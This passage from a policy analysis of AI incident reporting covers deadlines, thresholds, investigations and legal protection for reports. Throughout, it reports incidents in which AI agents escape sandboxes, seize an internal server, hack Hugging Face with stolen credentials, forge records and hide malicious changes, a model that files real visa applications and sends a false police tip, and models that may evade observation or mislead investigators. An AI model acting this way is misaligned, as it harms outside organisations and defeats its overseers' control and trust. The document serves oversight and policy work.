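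The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by December 6, although some news reports already call this an investigation. A spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expect proceedings in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). They also said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission makes that case, the companies will probably argue that the research exemption applies, and the outcome will affect every developer that tests unreleased models.

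### When the clock starts

A company that must report an incident needs to know when the reporting period starts. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that it and Hugging Face were probably looking at the same incident. If the rules in the table below had all been in force and had covered the attack, their deadlines, counted from that date, would have differed widely.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Report due |
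|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois | The developer learns of the incident | July 23 |
| Code of Practice, cybersecurity breach | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | July 25 |
| California | The developer discovers the incident | August 4 |
| Federal securities rules, for public companies | The company decides the incident is material to investors | Four business days after that decision |

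None of these reporting periods starts on July 11, when the attack began, so a company that is slow to detect an incident gets a later deadline. The securities rule also gives the company some control over timing, because the period starts with its own decision, although it may not delay that decision unreasonably.

It can also be unclear whose knowledge starts the reporting period. At OpenAI, on-call staff knew about the agents' message board by June 27, but the leaders who approved the July repair did not. If the agents' takeover of the internal server was itself a serious cybersecurity breach, and the on-call staff's knowledge was enough, a report under the Code would have been due on July 2, nine days before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could reply that nothing outside the company had yet been harmed.

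A company should set its own rule before lawyers settle such points. It can start the reporting clock when anyone on the response team first writes down a reasonable suspicion that an AI system caused reportable harm. The company loses a few days when the law would have allowed more time, but it gets a start date it can defend.

Article 73 requires the seller to report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm. The outer limit is 15 days, which can run from the day the deployer became aware of the harm, even if the seller learns of it later. If the deployer takes ten days to tell the seller, the seller may have only five left to report. Sellers therefore have a strong reason to include a notification deadline for deployers in their contracts.

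### Classifying incidents and sending partial reports

Somebody has to check each incident against the reporting thresholds. The hypothetical company with 100,000 agents has 50 real incidents a day. If a lawyer spends 15 minutes on each, that takes 12.5 hours a day, or two people's work. Most of that work can be avoided if the analyst who handles the alert answers a few factual questions, such as whether anyone was hurt, whether the agent reached personal data and whether it touched another organisation's systems. A lawyer then needs to review only the incidents with at least one "yes".

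A company that weighs only fines will report doubtful cases more readily in the EU than in California. Suppose a developer with €10 billion in annual turnover faces a maximum EU fine of €300 million for failing to report an incident, and thinks there is a 1% chance of being fined a tenth of that. The expected cost is €300,000, far more than the staff time for a report. In California, even a 1% chance of the full $1 million penalty has an expected cost of only $10,000.

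Companies also face risks beyond fines. Hoefer points out that a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident, because it sets out what the company knew and when. OpenAI faced demands for more information after it notified the AI Office, but also, in effect, after it failed to file a report on RubyGems, since the regulator had already heard about it.

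Most of the rules let a company report before it has all the facts. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report followed by a complete one, and California lets a developer amend its filing. Under the Code, a signatory sends updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. OpenAI wanted to finish investigating the Medicare breach before telling Australia, but under rules like these that would be a poor reason to wait.

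A useful first report separates what the company has confirmed from what it suspects. For example, a company might write, "An agent entered an outside server on July 11. We have confirmed this from two sets of logs. We do not know whether it copied any data." Regulators can act on the confirmed facts, and the company won't have to retract a guess.

### Preserving evidence

Under Article 73, a company must investigate without delay, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in ways that could affect later analysis of the causes. This restricts repair more than containment, because retraining the model or overwriting its system prompt could destroy evidence. Before making such a change, the response team should save a copy of the whole configuration and, if it can, tell the regulator.

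The rule may cause trouble when a quick fix would protect people. Suppose a fault makes a hiring system reject every applicant over 50, and changing one instruction would stop it. The company can pause the system, send the authority a short first report that day, and then make the change. It would be much worse off if it couldn't pause the system or if nobody on duty knew where to send the report.

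The Code also requires signatories to keep their incident documentation for at least five years. Latham & Watkins advises companies to include evidence preservation and defined roles in their incident-response protocols, and to keep their documentation current because the deadlines are short.

### One event under several laws

Imagine that in January 2028 a private ambulance company in an EU country uses an AI system to rank emergency calls. The system wrongly puts one call last, and the caller dies. The same fault sends other callers' medical details to an outside contractor. The ambulance company finds out at 9 a.m. on a Monday.

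The organization using the system must tell the seller immediately, and then the market surveillance authority. It must also notify the data protection authority of the leaked medical details by 9 a.m. on Thursday, under the 72-hour limit in the EU's general data protection law. The seller has at most ten days to report the death under Article 73. If the system runs on another company's general-purpose model and that company has signed the Code, it has its own ten days to report to the AI Office, counted from when it learns that its model was involved.

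Three companies are now reporting the same fault to three authorities, and each company has seen only part of it. The ambulance company has the call records, the seller has the ranking rules and the developer has the model, so their first accounts may well conflict. For instance, the ambulance company might blame the model, while the developer finds that the seller had instructed the model to rank calls from that address last.

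The companies can reduce the confusion by keeping one shared timeline of established facts, with a source for each entry, and basing all their reports on it. Each company would still decide what the law requires it to disclose to each authority, since the data protection authority needs to know whose records leaked and the AI Office mostly doesn't. If the companies later find a log showing that the bad rankings began a week earlier than anyone thought, all three authorities need the correction.

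## Where should the reporting threshold lie?

In the imagined ambulance case, the companies clearly have to report the incident, because somebody died. It is harder to decide what the law should require when an AI system goes wrong and nobody is badly hurt. Three kinds of threshold are possible.

A harm threshold requires a report once someone has suffered a specified kind of harm. A limit threshold requires one when a system breaks a limit set on it, whether or not harm follows. A near-miss threshold also covers events that could foreseeably have ended in harm or a broken limit but did not. A law with a limit threshold also needs a harm threshold, since a chatbot can hurt a user without breaking any limit.

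### The thresholds applied to the incidents of 2026

| Event | Harm threshold | Limit threshold | Near-miss threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet through an internal server (May) | No | Yes | Yes |
| An OpenAI agent enters the Medicare statistics portal (June) | Doubtful; OpenAI found no access to personal records | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents take administrator rights over the internal server (June) | No | Yes | Yes |
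| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face (July) | Yes, if damage to another company's systems is enough | Yes | Yes |
| An Anthropic model files 20 real visa applications (May to August) | Doubtful; the government processed none | Yes, since the task was to fill in a practice copy | Yes |
| An Anthropic model sends police a false tip (July) | Yes, if minor harm is enough | Probably | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 tries and fails to escape a test sandbox | No | No, if the sandbox held | Yes, unless the rule exempts tests designed to provoke escapes |

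Under a harm threshold, whether the seven events must be reported depends on how much harm the law requires. If it requires death, injury or a billion dollars in damage, as three of California's four categories do, none of the events qualifies.

The kind of threshold also affects when a company must report. Under a limit threshold with a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had until June 30 to report the takeover of its server, eleven days before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The report would not have stopped the tests, and a regulator might not have read it in time. But somebody at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents had done, and the leaders who approved the July repair might then have learned about the message board.

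A limit threshold also requires less judgement from on-call staff. The staff who misjudged the June alert at OpenAI could easily have said whether an agent held administrator rights that nobody had given it.

Wei and Heim offer a framework for choosing among such rules. They studied incident reporting in nine American industries, from nuclear power to healthcare, and identified seven choices that define a reporting system: its purpose, who reports to whom, the type of incident, how far a risk must have materialised, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives. The threshold is mainly a matter of how far a risk must have materialised, but the right level depends on the purpose, so some of the disagreement over thresholds is about what the reports are for. A system for learning needs many reports, including close calls, from people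 who don't fear punishment, while a system for holding companies to account needs clear duties and penalties. Wei and Heim found that few systems do both, because the two purposes often require opposite designs.

### The case for a low threshold

Near misses are far more common than disasters. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event.

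Counting more incidents makes it easier to measure whether a safeguard works. If one type of accident happens about four times a year, the yearly count typically varies by two by chance, so a company can't tell whether a new safeguard has cut accidents by a quarter. With 400 near misses a year, chance variation is only about 20, and a fall of a quarter would be obvious.

This reasoning holds only if near misses and disasters have the same causes. They often do in hospitals, where the wrong dose that a nurse catches in time is the same mistake that could kill another patient. The link is less certain with AI agents. A thousand late refunds reveal little about whether a model will deceive its developer, but failed attempts to escape a sandbox are much better evidence. The kind of near miss that a law requires companies to report therefore matters more than the number reported.

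Arnold and Llerena argue that a law requiring reports only of mass harm gives the government little it wouldn't learn from the news. They also object to making a company establish that an event demonstrates greater risk before it has to report, since reports are largely meant to help find that out. They would require reports of stolen models and loss of control even when no harm follows. They would also include events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or show that safety measures have failed.

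GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Internal use matters because the leading companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before releasing them, according to IAPS's *Scaling Securely*. A rule that covered only released products would have missed the Hugging Face and Medicare cases no matter how low its threshold, because both began inside OpenAI.

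The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would lower the threshold considerably. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, three of the bill's four triggers require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and loss of control of a model. On the commentary's reading, loss of control includes any escape from a test sandbox, which a developer would have to report within 72 hours.

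### The case for a high threshold

The Frontier Model Forum argues that broad definitions produce so many reports that the serious ones get lost. It would leave near misses to voluntary sharing, and says overly broad mandates could discourage companies from volunteering early warnings. Its members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in keeping the number down. But Wei and Heim, who have no such interest, also warn against thresholds so low that reports overwhelm the system.

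The cost per report is modest. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimates that each report takes engineers, managers and lawyers two hours in total, at an average of $126.29 an hour, or about $253. If the invented company with 100,000 agents reported all 50 of its daily incidents, it would spend about $4.6 million a year. If it also had ten near misses for every incident, reporting those would cost another $46 million a year. Much of the work would fall to engineers who are also needed to contain incidents.

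Reports also create legal risk. In a survey of healthcare providers cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if nobody could obtain the reports for a lawsuit. An AI company's report of a failed escape may also describe a weakness that the company hasn't yet fixed, which would help attackers if the report leaked. Leaving the technical details out of the first report would reduce this risk.

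Some complaints about low thresholds are about vague wording. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the definition of a reportable "critical" incident was still unsettled. A low threshold can be easier to follow than a high one if it is clearly defined. NHTSA defines a crash as any physical impact that results or allegedly results in damage, injury or death, and an employee can quickly check whether an event qualifies. California's phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" sets a much higher threshold, but lawyers still disagree about whether the Hugging Face attack met it.

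### Crash reports for automated vehicles

NHTSA has tried both a low threshold and a higher one. From 2021, it ordered companies to report every crash of a fully automated vehicle that caused any property damage. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined the reports from July 2021 to December 2024. The 1,692 records described only 977 separate incidents, partly because several companies had reported the same ones. The researchers set aside about a quarter of these incidents, mostly because they happened off public roads, a human was driving, or there was no actual crash. Of the remaining 736, they judged that a reasonable person might have reported only 22% to the police.

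In June 2025, NHTSA raised its threshold for reporting crashes of automated vehicles. Companies must still report any crash in which someone is taken to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, among other serious cases. They must now report a crash that causes only property damage if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated vehicle struck something. The agency also extended the deadline for reporting the worst crashes from one day to five, because its staff often took several days to follow up. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that companies will now spend 19,208 hours a year on 9,574 reports and updates, down from 31,319 hours.

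The change has disadvantages. Waymo (2025) said it could no longer compare its rate of all crashes, including minor ones, with that of human drivers, because no human benchmark uses the same mix of rules. CleanTechnica's *NHTSA Adjusts Autonomous Vehicle Rules Ahead Of Tesla Robotaxi Rollout* (2025) quotes the researcher Noah Goodall, who thinks outsiders may find it harder to spot patterns in the vehicles' errors. The public also lost access to the software version involved in each crash. That would be a serious loss for AI agents, since the invented retailer used the version number to trace its bad refunds to an update.

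This history supports starting with a low threshold and raising it once the authority knows which reports it uses. NHTSA could say from experience that minor collisions seldom gave it anything to act on. It has no comparable experience with near misses, because it never collected reports of them. When commenters proposed in 2026 that it should, the agency refused, saying this would increase the burden on companies.

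A crash is also much harder to hide than an agent's mistake. Other drivers see it, and the agency checks companies' reports against police records, news stories and complaints. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* notes that companies are more likely than ordinary drivers to report every qualifying crash, because breaking the rule is a business risk. Breaking a reporting rule is less risky when only the company knows what its agent did.

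### Pilots, stolen data and medical devices

Aviation has the best-known system for reporting close calls. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent more than two million reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1975, or roughly 40,000 a year, according to Wei and Heim. NASA runs the system and removes names from the reports, and the regulator generally can't use them to punish anyone. American railways copied the model, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part.

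The aviation figures show that people will volunteer near misses in large numbers if they trust the system. They don't show that AI companies would do the same, because most of aviation's reporters are individuals, while an AI company competes with others and worries about lawsuits. An engineer who sees an agent probing a server is more like a pilot than the company is. The figures don't show how much of aviation's safety is due to the reports either, because the industry also has strict certification, training and accident investigation.

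The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses several thresholds. A company must keep an internal record of every personal-data breach. It must notify the authority within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk, and it must tell the people affected if the risk is high. The internal record lets the authority check later whether the company graded its breaches honestly. A similar arrangement would suit AI incidents well because it preserves evidence about minor events without requiring companies to report them all to a regulator.

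The best data on the effects of breach notices come from American state laws. Wei and Heim cite research that found 10.1% fewer consumer complaints of identity theft where companies had to report breaches to the state attorney general. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies in those states did not report breaches even when thieves had taken the encryption key. In states that closed this gap, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. A mandatory threshold can therefore reduce harm, and a badly worded exception can undo part of the benefit. These figures don't measure the effects of the GDPR. They also come from a field where the harm is fairly familiar, whereas an agent's escape from a sandbox may have no victim to complain.

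Near-miss reporting is already compulsory for medical devices in America. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries, and also malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers' mandatory reports make up 90% of the regulator's central database. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that were hard to compare.

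A purely voluntary system for AI would therefore probably miss many incidents. However, the 90% figure does not measure how many of the reports are useful. It is also easier to judge whether a faulty pump would injure the next patient than whether a model will repeat an unusual action.

### How a threshold changes what companies do

A reporting threshold changes what companies do before they file any reports, including how they count incidents. Suppose the law required a report of any incident that cost more than $10,000. The invented retailer could avoid reporting its late refunds, which totaled $24,720, by counting them as 412 separate incidents of $60 each. A rule that groups events by their cause would prevent this.

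Severity levels are subject to the same pressure. If only incidents graded "high" go to the government, a manager has a reason to grade a doubtful one "moderate", which may also slow the response to it. A safer legal test would use facts that an outsider can check, such as whether the agent entered another organisation's system, and leave the company's own grades for organising its work. A threshold based on breaches of the company's limits has a similar weakness, because the company can reduce breaches by loosening the limits. The law would need to set a few limits itself, such as a ban on entering outside systems without permission.

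Wei and Heim warn that companies that fear litigation sometimes deliberately keep fewer records, which makes a reporting duty less useful.

The most damaging way a company can respond to reporting rules is to stop looking for incidents. OpenAI's costly search of its old logs led it to notify over 100 organisations. A competitor that never searched would have had nothing to report and might look safer. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar incentive when companies must report only what they find in their risk assessments. If the law sets no minimum for those assessments, a company can avoid reports by skipping them or doing them badly.

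NHTSA's broad definition of "notice" helps a little, because a company must act on information about a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. But the definition doesn't make the company search its own records, so AI developers would also need a duty to monitor a minimum share of their agents' activity and to state that share in every summary they send.

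Even with good monitoring, a fall in reports is hard to interpret. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that training could make observed escapes stop either because the model no longer tries or because it tries only when it thinks nobody is watching. Both would produce fewer reports. Matias and Zhang add that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, can give it an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem. A regulator should therefore treat a sudden drop in reports as a reason to check the monitoring.

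### Combining mandatory and voluntary reports

Most proposals would make reporting mandatory for serious events and voluntary for the rest. One proposal in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Companies could choose whether to report near misses and operational failures. CSET would also let the public report incidents, so victims such as Hugging Face could alert the government before the developer has noticed anything.

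The weakness of this division is that companies decide which near misses to report to the government, and the embarrassing ones are probably the most useful. Periodic summaries are a better compromise. Arnold and Llerena suggest that many events don't need an urgent report, and that laws could let companies combine and anonymise them. A summary costs less than hundreds of separate reports, and the company can't leave out a whole category without making a false statement.

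However, a summary can arrive too late. NHTSA collects reports of less serious crashes in a monthly list due on the 15th of the next month. If broken limits were reported the same way, OpenAI would have reported the June takeover of its server on July 15, four days after the attack on Hugging Face began. Some events therefore need a fast report even when they have harmed nobody, and the rule below allows for this.

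| Event | Report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Death, serious injury or major disruption; theft of a model's weights; an agent entering an outside system, or taking control of an internal one, without permission | Separate report | 72 hours |
| Any other broken limit | List with one entry per fault | 15th of the next month |
| Near misses | Number per million tasks, with the most serious described | Every three months |

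This rule would have produced fast reports on the Medicare portal, the server takeover and Hugging Face. The visa applications and the police tip would have gone into a monthly list. That is soon enough for a regulator but not for the police, so the duty to tell affected parties has to be separate and faster.

The threshold can also vary with a system's reach, meaning how much it can do and how many people it affects. NHTSA already applies more reporting rules to cars that do all the driving themselves than to cars that only assist a driver, because the software has more control. A company might require a fast report when an agent breaks a limit if that agent can move money or act on outside systems, but only a line in the monthly list if it drafts newsletters. The company would have to update an agent's classification whenever it gave the agent a new tool.

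### When deployment grows tenfold

A fixed threshold produces more reports as deployment grows, even if the systems get no worse. The table shows this for the invented company, which has one incident per 100,000 tasks, serious harm in one of every 1,000 incidents, and ten near misses for every incident.

| What the company must report | Reports a year with 10,000 agents | Reports a year with 100,000 agents |
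|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | About 2 | About 18 |
| All incidents | 1,825 | 18,250 |
| All incidents and near misses | 20,075 | 200,750 |

With 100,000 agents, the company would report almost twice as many incidents as the number of reports NHTSA expects each year from all the companies under its order. At ten or even a hundred times this size, reporting only serious harm would remain manageable, but reporting every near miss separately would be manageable only if software read nearly all the reports.

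The crash data show similar growth. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, counted 2,450 distinct incidents involving automated driving systems from 2021 to 2026. Only 828 of them happened before 2025. The other 1,622 happened in less than two years, more than three times the earlier yearly rate, even though NHTSA raised its reporting threshold partway through. Teoh and colleagues concluded that researchers can't keep reviewing the written accounts by hand as fleets grow. Jang used a language model to sort them instead, and regulators will probably have to do the same with AI incidents.

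The rise doesn't mean that the vehicles became more dangerous. As *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains, a system that covers more miles or serves more users has more chances to produce a reportable event. Waymo's driverless cars covered 20.9 million miles in Phoenix in 2024, up from 74,000 in 2020. Waymo publishes its mileage, but other companies release little or none, and NHTSA doesn't require them to. To avoid this gap, an AI reporting law should require companies to report how many tasks their systems perform along with the number of incidents.

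As the workload grows, it is better to keep the definition of a reportable incident fixed and change the form of the report. Raising the threshold each time would keep the number of reports down, but it would make figures from different years impossible to compare. A company could instead describe the first case of a new fault in full and afterwards report only how often it occurred, with a detailed account of a random sample. Arnold and Llerena argue that some events become less important to report once people understand them well, so regulators need the power to adjust the list of reportable events.

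A harm threshold has the opposite problem, because it can miss a large loss spread across many users. If a faulty update cost 1,000 retailers $24,720 each, the total would be almost $25 million, yet no retailer would have lost enough to attract attention. The threshold should apply to the total loss from one fault across all of a model's users. Only the developer can add up these losses, and only if its customers report them.

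### Open models and ordinary deployers

Many of those customers have no duty to report, because the state laws don't cover the retailer, the company that sold it the agent, or anyone running a smaller open model. In their memo responding to New York's law, Matias and Zhang argue that thresholds based on computing power can't account for the risks of agents. They would consider how autonomous a system is, where it is used and which tools it has. They also want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, because the developer of an open-weight model usually can't see what happens to copies on other people's computers.

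In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available AI models running on local machines could power a worm (a program that copies itself from one machine to another) that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Such an attack would probably go unreported under a law that covers only a handful of large developers.

There is still a good argument for starting with large developers. They run the most capable models, often with safeguards switched off, and they can afford to comply. Extending the full reporting duty to every business that uses an AI agent would burden small firms and send regulators a huge number of reports about minor problems such as late refunds. Matias and Zhang recognise this burden and want infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper.

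A lighter duty would fit most deployers better. They could send a short standard form to their supplier whenever an agent broke a limit, and report to the government only if the agent seriously harmed somebody or entered another organisation's system. People already tend to complain to the company they dealt with directly. In a European poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. Suppliers could pass the forms on to the developer, which could then spot a fault that appeared in many places.

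With an open model, there may be no supplier to notify. A company that hosts the model for others could collect the forms, and a deployer running it on its own servers could report to a public database. A criminal who releases a worm would not comply with a duty to report, so the authorities would have to rely on the worm's victims. Victims need a single place to report an attack, even if they don't know whose model was behind it or whether AI was involved. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center already does this for other emergencies, taking reports of events such as oil spills and railway accidents and passing each one to the right agency.

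## Who investigates an incident and spreads its lessons?

Passing a report to the right agency, as the Coast Guard's centre does with an oil spill, achieves little unless the agency finds out what went wrong and warns others with the same weakness. Wei and Heim list several uses for incident information, including preventing a repeat, spotting new risks, checking whether safeguards work and estimating risks for insurers. Most of these uses require more information than a first report contains, because a company usually files it before it knows the cause.

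How an incident is investigated depends on who receives the report. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from a developer and fine it. Developers that signed the Code of Practice must also supply the chain of events, the model's role, a root cause analysis and their corrective measures, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. California's Office of Emergency Services gets a much shorter report, and the state's attorney general handles enforcement. NIST, NSA and CISA invite reports under voluntary guidance, so a company can decline to send them evidence.

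Under all these arrangements, the company investigates itself unless an authority decides to look further. GovAI points out that even the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learned with the rest of the industry. It adds that the public heard about the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies that agents had breached.

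### Investigation by the company

A company can start investigating within minutes, and it already has the logs, the model and the people who ran it. OpenAI's 37-page report on the Hugging Face attack covers events from before the attack to the days after it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The report includes what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June, which no outsider could have written.

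The company also decides what its report leaves out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning and gives none of the employees' reasoning. The employees' reasoning probably matters more for preventing a repeat. On-call staff advised in June that the hacking test could continue. They may have been overworked, badly informed or following a poor rule, and each problem would need a different remedy.

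### Investigation by an invited outsider

OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research to study the attack. On July 29, the three organisations agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question and chose the period to be studied, June 26 to July 13.

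The original plan allowed two days at OpenAI's offices, with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out gaps in this material, and OpenAI invited the researchers back twice. They didn't get transcripts from nearly every agent active on the message board until the last visit, in mid-August, when they received a set of 1,196. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, said the team's understanding of the agents' motive "shifted greatly" during that visit. If the work had ended after two days, the published account might well have gotten the motive wrong.

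METR had already listed what a full investigation would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The table compares that list with what METR got.

| What a full investigation needs | What METR had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents |
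| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board that week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; the origin of the behaviour in training was outside the agreement |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | None |

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model, and said even its own researchers couldn't use it. That was a reasonable way to contain a model that had just attacked another company, but it left nobody able to test whether the model would do the same again. An investigator could in principle still decrypt the model and study it on an isolated machine.

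The agreement left out other subjects that would matter to a victim or regulator. METR could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, how far the agents had penetrated the company's systems, or whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. It also could not examine the days after July 13, when agents broke into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services for free. It needed the computing because three people could not read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, in six days. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that ran the other 5% of the agents. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no sign that Sol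 was lying, but it wasn't confident it would have noticed if Sol had been.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited verbatim quotations of the models' reasoning to thirty. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also admits it knew while editing that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators.

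Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that the company with the most at stake chose the investigators and what they saw. A reader commenting on a LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* went further and argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. That seems too harsh, because METR publicly contradicted OpenAI on why the agents attacked Hugging Face and reported forged records that OpenAI had played down. An investigator controlled by OpenAI would be unlikely to do either. But METR was independent only on the questions it was allowed to ask, and the next company to have an incident can refuse to let outside investigators in.

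### Investigation by a public body

The same reader wanted investigators to have the access that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has. The NTSB investigates air accidents in the United States and is separate from the agency that regulates airlines, so it can criticise the regulator too. It can compel companies to hand over evidence, and it takes charge of the wreckage and the flight recorders. The airline and the manufacturer supply technical experts, because the board can't know every aircraft as well as its builders do. Their lawyers may not take part, and the board alone determines the probable cause. It cannot order repairs, but it publishes recommendations and keeps a public record of whether the recipients carried them out.

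| | The company | An invited outsider | An accident board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | The company | Both, by agreement | The board |
| What evidence is available | Everything the company kept | What the company agrees to share | What the law lets the board demand |
| Who controls publication | The company | The outsider, subject to redactions | The board |
| Time to a full account | Weeks | Four weeks for METR, with a narrow scope | Often a year or more |
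| Main weakness | Self-interest | Dependence on the company's goodwill | Slowness, and a need for scarce experts |

Speed is the biggest obstacle to copying the NTSB. An airliner may fly for thirty years, so a finding about its rudder is still useful two years after a crash, but an AI developer may have replaced a model several times in those two years. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early ones to establish the basic facts. The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report about a month after an accident. An AI board could do the same, and focus its longer investigations on things that outlast any one model, such as how a developer rewards its models in training or who may stop a test.

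A board would also have to choose its cases. The NTSB can investigate every airliner crash because there are few, but METR documented 44 incidents of AI agents acting against their users' intentions in a single study of four developers, according to The Decoder. Few people can do this work, and most of them work for the companies or small research groups. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has proposed that the UK government coordinate the response to major incidents first and have investigators look for root causes afterwards. That order makes sense, but investigators need to secure the evidence during the response.

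### What GovAI recommends

GovAI proposes making independent investigations compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also makes four recommendations about what should happen before and after an investigation, and the Hugging Face case gives a reason for each.

Victims need a reliable way to trace an agent to whoever runs it. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it, even though its evidence included the name of OpenAI's server. Requiring agents to identify themselves would not be enough, because an agent that forges its own records could also forge an identifier. The developer's network gateway could instead add the identifier to outgoing traffic, but agents that bypass the gateway, as OpenAI's did, would send traffic without it.

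Developers should have to preserve specified data. Most of METR's transcripts were missing small pieces, partly because the agents' computing environments had restarted and wiped recent activity. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that held it. METR thinks the agents are unlikely to have altered the messages, but cannot rule it out. A copy stored out of the agents' reach would have shown whether the messages were altered.

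Developers should also have to plan how they will fix a failure, and somebody should check that they fixed it. The lessons should then reach the rest of the industry. OpenAI rebuilt its server in July, and an agent got out again within two days. An inspector who only asked whether the company had completed the repair would have missed the problem. A better check would be to put agents back in the repaired environment, with impossible tasks and no route to real systems, and see whether they got out.

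GovAI's remaining recommendation is to try out safe harbours, rules that shield a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly.

### Should candid reports have legal protection?

Plaintiffs can use a candid incident report in court against the developer that wrote it. Suppose an engineer writes, "We saw the agents attacking the server on Monday and let the test run." Other developers would learn from this that their own staff might misread the same signs. But if the agents attacked a company on Friday, that company could use the sentence in a negligence claim, as evidence that the developer had known about the danger for four days. The developer's lawyers will therefore want the sentence removed.

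*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that a safe harbour could overcome this reluctance by protecting companies from liability for taking part in a reporting scheme. The paper would pair this protection with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. The Frontier Model Forum also argues that information sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear it will lead to penalties or lawsuits.

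One argument against giving incident reports legal protection is that victims may need them as evidence to recover their losses. The threat of a lawsuit also gives developers a reason to prevent incidents. If reporting an attack removed liability for it, a developer could run a reckless test, promptly report it and leave others to pay for the damage. Even weaker protection might tempt companies to put every embarrassing fact in a protected report and then claim that nobody may ask about those facts.

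American aviation law protects accident reports without protecting the conduct they describe. Nobody may use the NTSB's conclusions about an accident as evidence in a suit for damages, but victims' families can still sue the airline, question witnesses and use the facts that investigators collected. The protection for pilots who report close calls excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations.

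A similar rule for AI would keep the engineer's sentence out of court, but the victim's lawyers could still obtain the logs and question the engineer. That is a better balance than immunity for the incident itself. The protection should apply only to companies that report on time and keep the evidence. It wouldn't remove the fear entirely, since lawyers could still use a public report to work out where to look. Nobody knows how much more AI companies would disclose in return, so it makes sense to run a pilot, as GovAI suggests, before writing the protection into permanent law.

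### Sharing between companies

Developers already have a private channel for warning one another. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about frontier AI risks, with Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the first participants. The agreement covers vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including hacking and acting autonomously. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models or improving response plans, and not to develop product ideas.

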